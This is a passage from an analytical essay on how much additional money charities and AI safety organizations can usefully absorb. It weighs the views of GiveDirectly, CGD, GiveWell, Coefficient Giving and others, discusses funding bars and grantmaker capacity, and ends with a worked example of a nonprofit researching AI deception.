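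Other charities can use only so much money because of the kind of program they run. Allardice's example is the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which spends roughly $100 million to $150 million a year on bednets. It can use nets only where malaria spreads, has to distribute them in the right season, and depends on partners to supervise the work. He estimates its funding gap at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, not billions.

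Later figures roughly support him. In March 2026, AMF listed a gap of $415 million, of which it needed $240 million immediately. GiveWell then granted $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the subject of its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), about $180 million of the grant will buy up to 80 million nets. The whole grant averages $92 million a year over the three years of the campaigns. But the ceiling can move without any change in AMF. If another donor stops paying for nets, AMF can use more money.

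Allardice distinguishes whether a program can absorb more money from whether more money will help, and thinks the answers often differ more as the program grows. In his interview with Dimagi, he cited the economist John List's estimate that 50% to 90% of programs lose a substantial share of their effect when they scale. This is a good reason to expect less from a large program than from its pilot, but not always a reason to stop funding it. A program that does ten times as much good per dollar as a funder requires could lose half its effect and still be an excellent use of money.

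Allardice has a stake in his argument that donors should look for programs that have a large market and don't depend on exceptional managers, because cash transfers do well on both criteria. He acknowledges this and asks readers to discount his views accordingly. He also refers donors to other organizations, and his account of 2020 does little to promote his own. His evidence about the strains of growth therefore seems more reliable than his view of which programs can grow.

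### Can donors spend $50 billion a year well?

The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, is more optimistic. CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* notes that the US government disbursed that much foreign aid in 2025, and that India spends about four times as much each year on social protection. World Bank trust funds, which donors can reserve for particular programs, paid out $26.6 billion in 2025, 42% more than the year before. Large institutions can therefore pay out such sums, but CGD concedes that not everything they do would meet a high standard, and suggests that donors restrict their gifts to the most cost-effective programs.

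CGD and Allardice disagree most clearly about what growth does to costs. Allardice thinks fast-growing organizations usually become less efficient for a while, as Uber did when it lost about $31.5 billion before its first operating profit. CGD cites an estimate by the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a humanitarian organization, that it could go from treating 600,000 severely malnourished children to 10 million a year within five years, while its cost per child fell from $67 to $44. Treating 10 million children would cost about $440 million a year at $44 each, compared with $670 million at $67. Both could be right, since costs might rise during the expansion and fall afterward. But the $44 figure is an internal forecast by the IRC, which would receive the money.

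CGD's writers disclose that they have worked closely with the IRC and with BRAC, another large charity they recommend, and so may be biased. One of them chairs the board of a teaching charity they also recommend. Their sample plan for spending $50 billion, which they call very rough, includes several one-time or multi-year costs, so it doesn't show that donors could spend $50 billion well every year. For example, graduation programs give very poor families an asset such as livestock, along with cash and coaching. Reaching 52 million people at $250 each would cost $13 billion, but once those people had been through the program, donors would need another use for the next $13 billion.

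The operators of Connect, a platform run by Dimagi, reply that the debate focuses too much on large charities and overlooks thousands of local organizations in sub-Saharan Africa. Connect contracts these groups to deliver services such as vitamin A supplements, checks the work digitally, and pays only for services it can verify. The operators estimate that more than half of the groups they have worked with could each deliver $1 million of cost-effective services a year, and that local groups could probably absorb billions in total. Because most of the groups would stay small, few would face the strains that Allardice describes.

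As of July 2026, 58 groups in 14 countries had delivered services through Connect, and its wider network had just over 200 groups. If half of that network could use $1 million each, they would absorb about $100 million a year. To reach $2 billion at the same success rate, Connect would need about 4,000 groups, and its operators admit they don't have strong evidence that thousands of capable ones exist. The $1 million figure is also a projection, which for a child health campaign assumes about 676,000 visits a year. A typical group in the larger campaigns Connect ran in 2025 made about 30,000. Those campaigns lasted only weeks or months, so a group could do more in a full year, but probably not 22 times as much without hiring many more people.

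Connect's operators say they have a strong interest in their conclusion and that their argument is partly a pitch to new donors. Allardice told them the problem was real and worth working on but would be hard to solve. He also doubted that telling local organizations what to deliver was the best way to use them.

### The same charity at two funding bars

How much money a program can absorb depends on how cost-effective a donor requires it to be. Allardice thinks donors could put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into cash transfers. But GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* estimates that GiveDirectly's main cash program is only about 30% to 40% as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grant, roughly the last one it would choose to make. By GiveWell's standard, the program can absorb nothing, however many families it could reach. A donor who would accept a third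 of GiveWell's return could reasonably say that it can absorb billions.

GiveWell compares programs with a benchmark, its original estimate of the good done by giving cash to very poor people, and in 2026 it lowered its bar from eight times that benchmark to six. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that this may lead to about $90 million in grants that GiveWell might not otherwise have made that year. If its total grantmaking rises from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026, as it expects, the lower bar would account for only about 15% of the increase. GiveWell's research team had also grown from 38 people to 79 in two years and was looking for larger grants, and cuts in foreign aid had opened new funding gaps. Most of the extra capacity therefore seems to have come from finding more opportunities rather than accepting worse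 ones.

Lowering the bar further could have a much larger effect. GiveWell now rates GiveDirectly's program at three to four times the benchmark. If the bar fell from six to three, cash transfers would qualify, and GiveWell's estimate of how much charities could absorb might rise by billions of dollars. GiveWell is also funding pilots to test whether a better version of the program could qualify sooner. *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) puts the pilots' own value at four to six times the benchmark, which is at or below the bar, so the grant makes sense mainly because a successful pilot could lead to something much larger.

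### What is short, and for how long?

A funder who knows the bar still has to know what an organization lacks before she can tell what to pay for. GiveDirectly's *What happens to your donation?* tells donors that its constraint "isn't readiness" but funding, and that it is building the capacity to deliver $5 billion a year by 2028. But in his interview, Allardice called GiveDirectly "rate limited" by the countries it works in and by its technology. Both statements can be true if GiveDirectly could use more money than it gets now, but not yet billions. According to CGD, GiveDirectly spent about $100 million on international programs in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. To reach $5 billion by 2028, it would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year. It has grown faster than that in only one year, and Allardice doesn't want to repeat it.

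GiveDirectly is trying to prepare by spending on its own organization. It has cut back on new programs and small fundraising efforts, and is winding down arrangements that are too complicated to manage at a larger scale. A donor who wanted it to deliver $5 billion in 2028 might therefore do more good now by paying for fraud monitoring and government relations than by sending the same money to families.

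Coefficient Giving also treats capacity as something that money can build. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient has halved its bar for global health and wellbeing, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At the new bar, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programs, Coefficient will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, up from an implied limit of about $50.

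Coefficient lowered the bar mainly because it expects much more money to arrive from its main donors and others. If so, programs that go unfunded today may be better than those still available to donors in a few years. Suppose the best unfunded program this year saves a life for $4,000, but more donors arrive and the best one left in 2028 costs $8,000 per life. Moving $1 million from 2028 to this year would then save 250 lives instead of 125. Coefficient's other reason, as in AI safety, is that grantees need time to grow, so spending now should help them "effectively absorb much higher amounts of future giving."

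Lowering the bar only lets more programs qualify, but a grantee that uses the money to train managers may do more good per dollar later, which is the kind of improvement Adler hoped for. Coefficient is lowering its bar and building capacity at the same time, so a rise in its giving won't show how much capacity it has built. It would be better evidence if the same grantees could spend much more in 2028 at the old bar of 2,000x.

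In September, Coefficient Giving began to pay for capacity more directly. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invites proposals for new funds, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem. It offers $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years to develop a plan, and $10 million to $50 million or more over up to three years to start work at scale. Coefficient will favor funds that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors over the next several years.

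The other donors may never come. Coefficient writes that the future money depends on the value of some extremely volatile assets, how much of that value goes to charity soon, and how much of that goes to global health. If each of these turned out to be half of what Coefficient expects, only an eighth of the expected money would arrive. Coefficient also calls its current increase a one-off surge, so a charity that doubles its staff in 2026 might have to lay off many of them in 2028 and get little lasting benefit from the strain of growing. Coefficient thinks the chance of much more money than it expects is about as large as the chance of little or none, and prefers to act now and adjust later. That is reasonable for a foundation with billions of dollars but riskier for a small grantee, which could protect itself by asking for several years of funding before it expands.

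### When the funder is the limit

CGD complains that too few people in global development can choose good programs for donors, much as Muehlhauser does about AI safety. It suggests that research organizations experienced in judging evidence, including parts of CGD itself, could help. Coefficient's grant to GiveWell was partly a way around its own limits, since it could give away $1 billion through a trusted partner without hiring many more people, but GiveWell's staff then had to find the programs.

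Sometimes the obstacle is the funder's eligibility rule rather than the recipient's ability to use the money. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, describes an OpenAI Foundation program that gives small organizations no more than 10% of their annual budgets. The cap makes the grants easy to use, and the first round reached 208 groups. But applicants must be located in the United States and work mainly there. Vota argues that a health charity in Kisumu, Kenya, with a $3 million budget could use $300,000 as easily as one of the same size in Cleveland, but it can't apply.

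Muehlhauser's own claim met objections. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, commented on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He named five AI safety organizations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why money was sitting in accounts instead of going to them. He admitted that he hadn't thought the list through.

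Muehlhauser replied that a good organization could have a funding gap for several reasons. It might be trying to rely less on Coefficient, or its uses for the money might do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar. It might have found uses for more money soon after its last grant, when Coefficient's staff had no time to investigate again, or it might still be waiting for a review. Alexander had asked only that the extra spending do more good than harm on average, a much lower bar than Coefficient's. So even if he is right that the five groups can absorb $50 million, Coefficient could be right not to give them all of it. But if their uses for the money would meet Coefficient's bar and the groups are just waiting for a review, the field is losing useful work because its largest funder is short of staff.

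Another commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. With about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and about 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would have only 28 people to fund, and many of those work at companies that need no grants. One of Coefficient's grantmakers answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to count everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. That seems like the right comparison, but nobody in the exchange had a figure for it. Much of a grantmaker's work also goes into creating organizations, which takes far longer than renewing a grant. Muehlhauser said that a shortage of founders was another obstacle, though grantmakers with more time could find more of them.

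A funder can also increase its own capacity by checking each grant less. Coefficient Giving now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated an AI safety grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions save everyone time, and they may be no worse when a proposal is clearly good. But if they lead to more poor grants, the funder will have increased its capacity by accepting lower returns, perhaps without noticing. Asking whether the limit is on the funder's side or the recipients' can also expose the kind of pretext that aid economists warned about.

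### What carries over to AI safety research?

AI safety groups also need managers and time to train people, and their funders also have to choose a bar. But the most money these groups could use is much harder to estimate. CGD could calculate the cost of a graduation program by multiplying the number of poor people it could reach by $250, but nobody can count the useful findings about deception in AI models that remain to be made. Research also seems harder to expand. Coefficient finds that the research and advocacy it funds in global health scale less readily than the delivery of health programs. If the same is true of AI safety, halving the bar would add less to the amount the field can use.

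It is also harder to find out whether money given to AI safety did any good. GiveDirectly reports that 87 cents of each dollar donated to its main program reaches a poor family as cash. That figure measures delivery, but hundreds of studies of what families do with cash connect it to results. A verified visit through Connect is weaker evidence, since a worker could rush through it, but researchers can check later whether fewer children died. A safety group can report that it hired ten people and published eight papers, but it may take years to learn whether those papers made an AI system safer, if anyone ever does. The group could also have learned less from other people's research while it was growing.

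Much of Coefficient's giving is meant to produce a few large successes, which makes failure difficult to recognize. At the Asterisk event, Berger said that perhaps 1% of the bets in such a portfolio would produce all of its value. If each grant has an independent 1% chance of a major success, a funder who makes 100 grants has a 37% chance of seeing none (0.99 to the power of 100). One poor year would therefore be weak evidence of how well the field had absorbed the money. But a funder could easily use the same reasoning to excuse bad grants for a long time. Berger also said that much of philanthropy has "painfully weak feedback loops", and praised GiveWell for using household surveys to check the effect of bednets it had paid for.

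Growth in spending is a poor measure of growth in the field's capacity. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety and related work, about as much as in the whole of 2025. The number of good researchers can't have grown twelvefold in that time. The increase must mostly reflect how fast Coefficient was making decisions, how large its grants were and how many years they covered. Coefficient calls the dollar figures a proxy and says it puts impact ahead of moving money.

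An outsider can learn a little more from individual grants. According to TNW, Redwood Research received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over the next two years. They presumably liked how Redwood used the earlier money, and they know much more about its work than an outsider does, but they are judging their own earlier decision. As an independent check, outside researchers could read undated samples of Redwood's work from before and after the expansion and say which pieces changed how they think or what they do.

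Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. A new organization has no record of growth, so a funder has to judge its leader and plans instead. If Resolution does well, its success will be evidence that a good leader can be the missing input, and that a field can sometimes absorb much more money through one new group than through small increases for many existing ones. Its success won't show that the field has many more such leaders.

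AI safety groups also risk not receiving the money they expect. Much of it would come from shares in AI companies, so a fall in the price of those shares could leave groups unable to pay the people they had just hired. TNW points out that the money for outside scrutiny of AI companies might then shrink just when it was most needed.

### A full statement about the nonprofit

Suppose someone tells a funder that a nonprofit studying deception in AI models "can absorb $5 million". The funder asks the director what each extra million would do. The two people the director wanted to hire have taken jobs at an AI company since the estimate was made, so the second million is now worth less than it was then.

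| Extra money this year | What it would pay for | Useful studies |
|---|---|---|
| First million | Computing that researchers are waiting for | 4 |
| Second million | Two less experienced researchers | 1.5 |
| Third million | The project that nobody is keen to lead | 1 |
| Fourth million | A bigger office and a conference | 0.5 |

The funder requires every million dollars to produce at least two studies that outside experts find useful. The nonprofit can spend $1 million more this year and still meet that bar, or $3 million more if the funder halves the bar. In three years it could spend $5 million more a year and meet today's bar, if it first finds two research leads. Each would run a team that costs $2 million a year and produces five useful studies, and the other $1 million would still pay for computing. The funder has checked that her staff could review a larger grant within a month,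 so the limit is on the nonprofit's side.

To test the $1 million figure, the funder could look at how long experiments wait for computing and what happened the last time the nonprofit bought more. The claim is plausible if researchers wait three weeks for every run, but if the machines sit idle at weekends, the nonprofit may need better scheduling instead. She could also ask outside experts, a year later, how many useful studies the extra computing had made possible. A single disappointing year should lower her estimate, but she would need several years, or several similar nonprofits, to distinguish a true average of four useful studies a year from an average of two with much confidence. If useful studies arrive independently, the chance of getting one or none in a year is about 9% when the average is four and about 41% when it is two.

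The best evidence for the $3 million figure would be what similar groups produced after hiring less experienced researchers or giving a project to a reluctant leader. Experts could also rate the director's list of projects without knowing which ones the grant would have to include. Whether to halve the bar is a separate question that depends on what other groups could do with the money. If another group could produce one and a half studies with the third million, the funder should give it to that group, even though the nonprofit could also use it.

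The $5 million figure is the least certain because it depends on people the nonprofit hasn't found. The funder could pay for a search now and promise the rest only when the leads accept. If good candidates decline because of the salary, more money may solve the problem. If nobody suitable applies at any salary the nonprofit could reasonably offer, it may have to train leads from its own staff, and three years may be too short for that. Once a lead has been there for a year, the funder can check whether the new team is producing studies at the expected rate and whether the senior researchers are still producing theirs. If only one lead joins, the nonprofit can use about $3 million a year at today's standard, and the other $2 million should go to a group that already has someone to lead the work.
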